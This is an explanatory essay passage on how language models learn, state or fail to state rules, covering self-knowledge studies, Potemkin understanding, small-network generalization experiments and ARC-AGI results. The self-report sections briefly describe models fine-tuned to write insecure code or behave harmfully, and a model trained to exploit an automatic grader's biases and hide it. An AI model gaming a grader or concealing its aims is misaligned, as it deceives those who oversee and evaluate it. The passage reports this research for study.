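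Suppose an invented language forms regular plurals by adding *-ka*. A learner might add *-ka* to new nouns and state the rule, add it without being able to state the rule, state the rule but use other endings, or do neither. Researchers have found examples of all four in language models.

### Invented languages in a prompt

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, three tasks of this kind. In one task, the models read short texts with nine invented nouns. Some nouns took *-ka* in the plural (*mawg*, *mawgka*), and each of the others had its own ending. The models then filled in the plurals of six new nouns and explained how they had chosen.

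| Model | Regular nouns in the text | New plurals with *-ka* | Runs that named *-ka* as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5 of 9 | 76% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 3 of 9 | 57% | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 9 | 42% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 9 | 5% | 0 of 15 |

So o3-mini both used the rule and stated it in many runs. GPT-4o's 42 percent is weak evidence that it used a rule without stating it, because about three quarters of the plurals in that text ended in *-ka* and the model may have favoured a common ending.

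In another language, each phrase had a marker word followed by a content word, and each marker went with its own group of content words. Here o3-mini neither used nor stated the grammar. It rejected nearly every test sentence, including the grammatical ones. In many runs, its explanation was that it had found no general rule and had compared the sentences with the examples, which is consistent with its answers. GPT-4o distinguished markers from content words but never identified which markers went with which content words.

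The third task was closer to Reber's. The models judged strings such as *XXVJ* (correct) and *XXTJ* (incorrect) and received feedback. Both models improved with practice. They were better at judging strings and answering questions about the rules when the grammar was simpler.

If the examples are still in the prompt when someone asks a model for the rule, the model may work out a rule from them instead of reporting the one it used.

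### Naming a city from distances alone

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) avoids this problem by putting the examples in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a meaningless name. One gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, so the model could not just pick a near neighbour.

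The researchers then asked the models which city each name stood for, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models gave the right city 56 percent of the time. They also often picked a food eaten there over foods from neighbouring countries, although no training example mentioned food.

In a second task, the models learned 19 arithmetic functions with random names, from examples that each gave one input and its output. They could then write a correct definition of most of the simple functions, such as *x* + 14, and could work backwards from an output to its input. They struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition. In a third task, they learned the bias of a coin from single flips. Distinguishing a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models gave the correct value the higher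 probability in 22 of 24 cases.

When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. This suggests that the fine-tuned models probably combined the examples during training, perhaps by linking "City 50337" to a concept of Paris they already had. They are unlikely to have recalled individual examples and worked out the answer when asked.

The names seem to have helped. In another version, each training example followed one of two unnamed functions. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two functions from a list. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

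### Models that describe their own habits

A hidden rule can also be about the model's own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit and found that the models could describe it, although the training data contained no such description. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three experiments with open models from Google and Alibaba in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). One model learned to choose risky gambles over safe rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. The rest learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring".

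The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100 percent of the time for gambles, 85 percent for code, and 66 and 56 percent for the two secret words. These figures come from models in which the researchers had changed only one layer, in the simplest way possible.

Adding a single direction to the activations of the original model gave almost the same results. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had proposed that many such results arise because fine-tuning in effect adds a constant direction that pushes the model towards a general concept. If the concept is risk, the push would make the model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The habit and the report would then have a common cause, and the model would not need to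 examine its own decisions to describe them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the same evidence as a sign that models have some access to their internal states. It also cites work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes. The model could report the weights accurately, which is harder to explain as a push towards one concept.

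Self-reports can also change with further training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then trained them not to. The models rated themselves as more harmful while their behaviour was harmful. A direction that represents harm could again explain both the behaviour and the ratings.

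### Does a model know itself better than it knows other models?

*Looking Inward* (2024) uses a stricter test that compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data, so the researchers concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

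In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much less favourable conclusion for models without such training. They measured 12 models, some of them the same model with and without written reasoning, on nine kinds of behaviour. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, which they measured separately for each exam subject. They then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated the correlation with the real ones:

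| Question | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| About itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test questions (average) | 0.35 |

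The last figure has an advantage because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. But each model's answers about AI agents in general also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. Models from the leading laboratories showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. On harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

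These results are compatible with those on fine-tuned habits. A model trained to take risks has one strong tendency with a familiar name. Blandfort and Pawar asked about the situations in which a tendency appears more or less often, which are harder to put into words.

### Using a rule without stating it

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) describe a clear case of a model learning rules that it did not report in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings of five words as true or false by a simple rule, such as "contains the word *lizard*". To check that the model had learned the intended rule, they altered the strings, for instance by changing *paris* to *parisian*. For ten kinds of rule, GPT-3 was more than 90 percent accurate on both ordinary and altered strings.

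But when the researchers asked GPT-3 to state the rules, it failed on all 200. Training it on correct explanations hardly helped, and its accuracy stayed at zero for seven of the ten kinds of rule. GPT-4, which had the examples in its prompt and no extra training, correctly stated 72 percent of the rules from the three kinds it was best at applying. GPT-3's failure shows that a model that accurately applies even a very simple rule may still be unable to state it. Later models wouldn't necessarily fail too, because GPT-3 is old and wasn't trained to follow instructions.

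Training can sometimes bring out such knowledge. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different known habits, then trained one small set of extra weights to make any copy describe its habit. Without the extra weights, Qwen3 models of every size correctly described habits not used to train these weights less than 10 percent of the time. With them, the smallest model was right 38 percent of the time and the largest 77 percent.

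The extra weights also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automatic grader's biases and to hide this. With them, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 before, but it never mentioned the aim that linked them all, which was getting high scores from the grader. As with a probe, success shows that the information was in the model, but not that the model could have reported it without the added training.

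### Describing one method and using another

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths but said that it had carried the one. It therefore described a method it had not used and left out the one it had.

A likely reason is that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition from different kinds of text. Training on sums rewards any internal method that gives the right answer, while training on explanations rewards descriptions like those people write, which usually involve carrying. Neither kind of training requires the explanation to match the model's own method.

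Both methods give 95, so nobody could have detected this mismatch from the answer. Other mismatches are visible in behaviour, because the model states a rule correctly and then breaks it.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

GPT-4o once correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named such cases after Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them.

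They argue that a few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model might pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

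The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could apply the concepts they had correctly defined. When judging whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. They failed 40 percent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them.

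In a separate test, models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. A model with an unusual but consistent idea of a concept would not contradict itself, so such an idea cannot explain GPT-4o's errors.

In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that people also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers had not tested people on the same tasks. The critic also complained that the published error rates were doubled. The researchers did double the classification error rates, so that guessing would score 1, but the critic wrongly halved the other two rates as well.

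Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, the model's later answers improved only modestly. But they have no human results, so they can't establish that people would never show the same pattern. Their evidence for the mismatch doesn't depend on comparing models with people, and the critic accepts it as some evidence that the models generalized badly.

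A model may also fail to apply a concept for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes this point about models in general and names the splitting of text into tokens as one source of errors. A model that receives words as tokens has no direct access to their letters, which might make rhymes and syllables difficult. This splitting is a less likely explanation for mistakes in game theory.

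*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that models describe and execute procedures along separate internal pathways, and that training on next-token prediction makes reliable execution impossible because models don't bind tokens to abstract roles. But Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B does bind tokens to abstract roles in repetition puzzles. The seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are also old now, and current models may have quite different error rates.

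### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought helps a model get around its fixed number of layers, because the text it has already written serves as memory. To add 478 and 256, it can write 8 + 6 = 14, then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and read off 734. Each step requires only a small sum and the carry from the step before, so the model can add longer numbers by writing more steps, without needing more layers.

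By writing out its steps, a model can follow a procedure that it may be unable to perform in a single pass. The weights only have to supply one step at a time, because the text keeps the earlier steps available. Claude's account of carrying could therefore be true of an answer it worked out in writing, even if it is false of an answer it gave immediately.

More explanation in the prompt doesn't always help, though. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models worked answers to mathematics problems. Some prompts paired a wrong answer with a right one, and others also explained the mistake. The models usually did better without the explanations. For example, Cohere's Command R model corrected 31 percent of wrong answers to school arithmetic problems without explanations and 25 percent with them. Models that had seen no explanations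 could still write their own, and people rated these about as highly as explanations by models that had seen some. All the prompts included the steps of the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that steps are unnecessary.

A model's written steps may also have little effect on its answer. It could compute 734 another way and write out the columns because worked sums usually include them. Changing a step and letting the model continue is one way to check. If someone replaces 13 with 14, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 744, unless it corrects the error, while a model that doesn't use them will still answer 734.

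*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) includes a case in which a model's answer was inconsistent with its reasoning. Models had to judge definitions of software terms, including some definitions that the researchers had made wrong. One definition left out an essential element, that a computer loads pages of memory only when a program refers to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 included this element in its reasoning but still accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both of the models that reasoned in writing accepted a false definition that at least one model without written reasoning rejected.

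The researchers conclude that the information in Claude's reasoning did not influence its verdict. But they suggest that models sometimes fill a gap in a definition instead of noticing it. If Claude judged the completed definition, its reasoning did affect the verdict, because it made a faulty definition look correct. One test would be to delete the added element from the reasoning and check whether Claude then rejects the definition.

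## Does scale alone produce usable abstractions?

Newer language models solve puzzles that defeated older ones, and they are often larger, so it is tempting to give size the credit. In the strict sense, *scale* means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used in training. But developers usually change several other things at the same time:

- the variety of the data, since a million puzzles can use 50 different words or 10,000
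- the training objective, which determines what counts as an error
- reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed
- reasoning and tools at use, such as how much a model can write before it answers, what it can remember and whether it can run code.

An abstraction is *usable* if it transfers to new cases and can be combined with others. A model with a usable "repeats the first" rule could apply it to unfamiliar words and use it as one step of a longer task, such as repeating the first word and then giving its opposite. Experiments on small networks can change one factor at a time, but they mostly test transfer. The hardest tests of large models also require combination, but the models tested differ in many ways at once.

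### More variety in the same amount of data

Li and Webb, who varied how many tokens had a fixed role in their ABA and ABB puzzles, also varied the training data in three other ways. Each time, they tested for the rule by swapping the average activations for the two patterns. They took the averages at the third item of the worked example, over 1,000 puzzles of each kind built from the same tokens. In a new ABA puzzle, they then changed the activation *z* at that position, in every layer at once:

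new *z* = *z* − ABA average + ABB average

This swaps the role but keeps the information about the particular token. After *lamp river lamp*, a network that uses the role should now complete *stone cloud* with *cloud*. The *flip rate* is the percentage of puzzles in which the answer switches this way.

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
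| Number of different training puzzles | 200 | Near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0 | None | 98 |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | Near 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

The first row is the least surprising, because networks trained on 200 puzzles memorized them and failed on new ones, so they had no general method to disturb. Adding puzzles increases both the amount of data and its variety. The vocabulary experiment separates the two by training every network on two million puzzles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new puzzles, but their flip rate was only 5 percent when they first became accurate, compared with close to 100 percent for networks with 500 tokens.

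The experiment with ten rules used patterns of five items, such as ABCBA, while the original two rules used patterns of three. The longer patterns could therefore account for some of the rise from 5 to 95 percent.

Li and Webb also compared two sizes of network on the 50-token vocabulary, and in this case extra parameters delayed the general method. The larger network, with 86 million parameters, needed about 6.5 times as many training steps to adopt the general method as to become accurate. The smaller one, with about half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96 percent when it did. The researchers suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical shortcut.

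### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to these puzzles because it compares words directly, so the transformer's design might explain the result. To test this, Li and Webb removed its features one at a time, using the largest vocabulary. The flip rate stayed at 100 percent when either each position had its own weights or queries, keys and values shared weights. It averaged about 90 percent when a small learned network replaced the usual comparison of queries with keys.

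They then trained a plain network without attention, which received the whole puzzle as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. With few tokens and fixed roles, it failed on reversed roles, as the transformer did. Attention therefore speeds up learning here but is not necessary for it.

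A second task gave similar results. The networks read sequences such as *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* and had to supply *tall*. Li and Webb swapped the internal label that links the query to the first or second pair. The swap flipped the answer 100 percent of the time when tokens could appear as either names or attributes, and 44 percent of the time when each token was always one or the other.

These experiments are better evidence about the effect of variety than about large models. The networks developed the first stage of the circuit found in Llama3-70B, which turns words into roles, but not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads that apply the rule to a new case. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations at the last position until the right word was in the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when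 training includes more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. They don't know how the network without attention carries out the task.

### Data that reward a shortcut

More variety does not always help. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, to predict whether a path connects each pair of points. Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points each, they almost never got every pair right. None of the networks generalized, even when the researchers added layers and tried many different training settings.

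The networks had learned the heuristic that two points with many neighbours are probably connected. This is usually true in a random graph. It fails when a graph has two separate clusters, because every point has many neighbours but no path leads from one cluster to the other.

Transformers can run an exact algorithm for finding which points in a graph are connected. Let *A* be a table with a 1 wherever two points are neighbours or are the same point, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself gives *A*², whose entries are above zero for pairs of points at most two steps apart. One attention layer can multiply three copies of its input together, so it can compute *A*³ and connect points up to three steps apart. A second layer can compute (*A*³)³, or *A*⁹, and *L* layers can reach 3^*L* steps. Ye and colleagues proved that this is the exact limit for a simplified transformer with no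 negative weights.

This limit explains why the network learned the heuristic from random graphs. With two layers, the algorithm can't connect points that are ten steps apart. If the training data contain many such pairs, the network can reduce its error on them only by relying more on the number of neighbours. If the algorithm can connect nearly all the pairs, the heuristic mainly causes errors on disconnected graphs, and training suppresses it. When the researchers removed graphs with distances of more than nine steps, a standard two-layer transformer learned to solve the chains and improved on the clusters.

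Training graphs that are too easy cause a different problem. A one-layer network has the capacity to handle distances of up to three steps, but networks trained on distances of at most two did not learn to handle three. This may be why adding layers didn't help. A three-layer network has the capacity to handle 27 steps, but two points in a 20-point graph are at most 19 steps apart, so no training graph would have tested the network's full range.

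The amount of variety mattered less than which method it rewarded. Variety made word associations unreliable in Li and Webb's puzzles, but in the random graphs it included cases that only the heuristic could handle.

### When a network generalizes first and memorizes later

A general method can also disappear with further training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

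A network trained on sequences from Markov chains can predict the next state in two ways. It can count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. In the sequence A B A B A C A, for example, B followed A twice and C followed A once, so the network can give B a probability of about two thirds. The network can also work out which of its training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's transition probabilities. Recall can predict well from a shorter sequence, but it fails on a chain that was not in the training data.

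Both methods also have a cruder version that looks only at how often each state occurs and ignores the order. The researchers therefore distinguished four phases, and all the networks began with the crude general method. What happened next depended on the number of training chains:

| Training chains | What the network did after the first phase |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorized the chains |
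| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalized to new chains, then memorized the training chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Continued to generalize |

The researchers had to estimate the upper threshold by extrapolating from smaller numbers of chains, because the change to memorizing is so slow near that threshold.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each method. In the better general method, the first layer records which state came before each position, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. In the better memorizing method, the second layer averages information about all pairs of neighbouring states into a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers copied this summary from one chain's sequence into another's, the network used the first chain's table. The summary is an abstraction because it stands for the same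 chain across many sequences, but the network used it to look up a stored table.

The two thresholds have different causes. The lower one depends on whether the general or the memorizing circuit forms first. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the number of chains at which networks began to generalize, and speeding up memorization by supplying the identity of the current chain raised that number tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on storage. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, it grew roughly exponentially with the size of the summary, up to a point. A larger network might therefore need more varied data before it stops relying on memorization, which fits the delay in Li and Webb's larger network.

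### Learning to multiply

The training objective can determine the outcome even when the network and data stay the same. In long multiplication, each column of the answer combines several products and a carry. For 47 × 36, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens give 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and the carry makes 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The hundreds give 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the answer is 1,692. A network that has a column's running sum, such as 49, can get both the digit and the next carry from it.

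In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. A two-layer network got about 81 percent of the digits right but fewer than 1 percent of the answers. It first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between, most of which depend on many products and carries. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

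The researchers then trained the two-layer network in two other ways. In one, the training examples at first included the written steps, which the researchers removed a few symbols at a time until only the numbers and the answer remained. This network got every test answer right. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

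The other way was to add a second objective:

total error = error in predicting the answer + *λ* × (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

The second term of the training objective, weighted by *λ*, was averaged over the columns and two attention heads. With this term, the network reached 99 percent accuracy. The original network therefore had enough layers and parameters for multiplication, but ordinary training did not find the right weights. However, Bai and colleagues supplied the running sum as an intermediate variable, so the result doesn't show that a network would discover it without help. They also acknowledge that their objective suits only this task.

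The study by Bai and colleagues also doesn't show that scale is useless. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's summary describes the standard network as trapped however large it becomes, but the experiment compared only two fairly small networks. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 percent after fine-tuning. They regard this as a plateau, but it is much closer to success than 1 percent. That model may also have had different data and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

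*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that multiplication is difficult because the numbers are written as a single line of digits. If the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument against treating multiplication as inherently hard for neural networks. But a designer who chooses the grid and a network that repeats local steps has already supplied part of the solution, so the result is weak evidence about what a language model would learn from text.

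### The record on ARC-AGI

Large models have improved very quickly on Chollet's ARC tests. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle as ConceptARC. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the rules and goal, and plan a series of moves. Planning requires combining rules, so these games test both parts of a usable abstraction.

Chollet and colleagues reported o3's score in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported the first scores on the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the foundation's scores for GPT-6 Astra's successor in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

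| Test | Date | System | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, at launch | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 |
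| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. These results refute predictions that systems built on language models would stop improving while still far worse than people at unfamiliar puzzles. Memorized answers could not have produced these results, because the player has to discover each game's rules while playing.

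They don't show that scale was responsible. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The two test setups also show how much can change while the weights stay the same. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning:

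| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (percent) | Adapted setup (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Keeping the reasoning raised the score by about 60 points at medium effort, and more effort raised it by 24 points in the standard setup. Neither gain can come from more parameters or training data. The result also shows that a low score can reflect lost memory as well as a missing abstraction.

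*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the harness, the software around the model. But the standard score of 62.7 percent was already far above any score at the test's launch. Better memory can preserve useful reasoning, but the model has to produce that reasoning first.

Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent the year before, and that the winning systems could run offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and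 another step checked and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design, training and use rather than to any single component.

To measure the effect of scale, researchers would have to train a series of models that differ only in size or amount of data, then give each the same reinforcement learning, memory and time. No two systems in the record above meet these conditions.

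### A proof with a new construction

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly outperforming the standard approximation methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

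Such a proof is strong evidence that AI systems can combine ideas, because it has to join known ideas with new ones in an order that nobody had published. The construction is hard to explain if these systems can only rearrange familiar solutions. The proof checker Lean has confirmed each step in a formal version of the proof.

A single proof can't establish whether scale was necessary, because there is no smaller model to compare against. The larger model might have been needed, or a smaller one might have found the same construction with more attempts. The proof's correctness also doesn't depend on how the system found it. A system that made thousands of attempts and recognized the one that worked would produce the same text as a system that found the right idea on its first attempt.

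### What the main positions say now

Chollet's doubts about scale come from his distinction between similarity and programs. In 2024 he and Knoop recommended combining neural networks with a search for programs. Frieder's entry fits this advice because it writes programs and tests them on the examples. A defender of language models can reply that a trained network now writes the programs in an ordinary programming language, so designers don't have to build a special search for puzzles. Despite the high scores, ARC Prize plans harder tests as systems improve. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

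Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a compact notation of its own, and used them to track the game and plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this result "extraordinarily vindicating". The result supports his view that symbols are useful for such tasks, but it is weaker support for the view that designers have to build them in, because the model produced the notation itself. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how the system works, so they can't rule out built-in machinery. For him, the main question is how robust the ability is.

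Case and Danger directly test built-in machinery in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network and instead searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. Built-in rules can therefore need very little computation and add to what a network does, but the best systems of 2026 scored far higher. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

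The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum holds a related position, though it concerns causal models more than symbols. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), he and three colleagues argued that people use causal models to explain what they see, and that machines should start with basic knowledge of objects and other minds. The transformer that predicted orbits without favouring Newton's law illustrates the failure he has in mind. GPT-6 Astra's game notes are some evidence against the claim that machines need such knowledge at the start, since it built usable models of unfamiliar games. But its training had already exposed it to an enormous amount of human knowledge, while children build their models from much less.

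Griffiths and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks now combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, abilities that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. They also point out that these networks learn mostly from data that symbolic systems, such as natural and programming languages, helped to produce. This fits Li and Webb's finding that the structure and variety of the data matter more than the architecture. It also limits what we can conclude about scale from the success of large models, because a larger collection of text and code contains more of this structure as well as more words.

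A more optimistic view treats deep learning as program synthesis, in which training searches through possible weights, which act as programs, and tends to find simple ones that explain the data. The best example is the network that learned to add by rotating around circles. This can be a fair description of training, but some of the small networks described above show that the search doesn't always end with a general program. Training on random graphs strengthened a heuristic even though the network could have run the algorithm, and training on multiplication got stuck. With a few hundred Markov chains, networks found a simple general program but then replaced it with memorized tables, because that reduced the training error further.

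In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Marcus also expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be checked. ARC-AGI and formal proofs both have results that are easy to verify, and reinforcement learning is easier to apply to such tasks because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

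A gap of this kind could mean that a model's abstractions don't transfer to open-ended work, or that the model has had too little feedback on what makes an open-ended result good. For example, a model might learn the rules of an unfamiliar board game well enough to win, then write advice for another player. If the advice recommends illegal moves, the model has failed to carry the rules over to a new task. If the advice follows the rules but is tedious or badly suited to a beginner, the model has carried them over, and the weakness has another cause.
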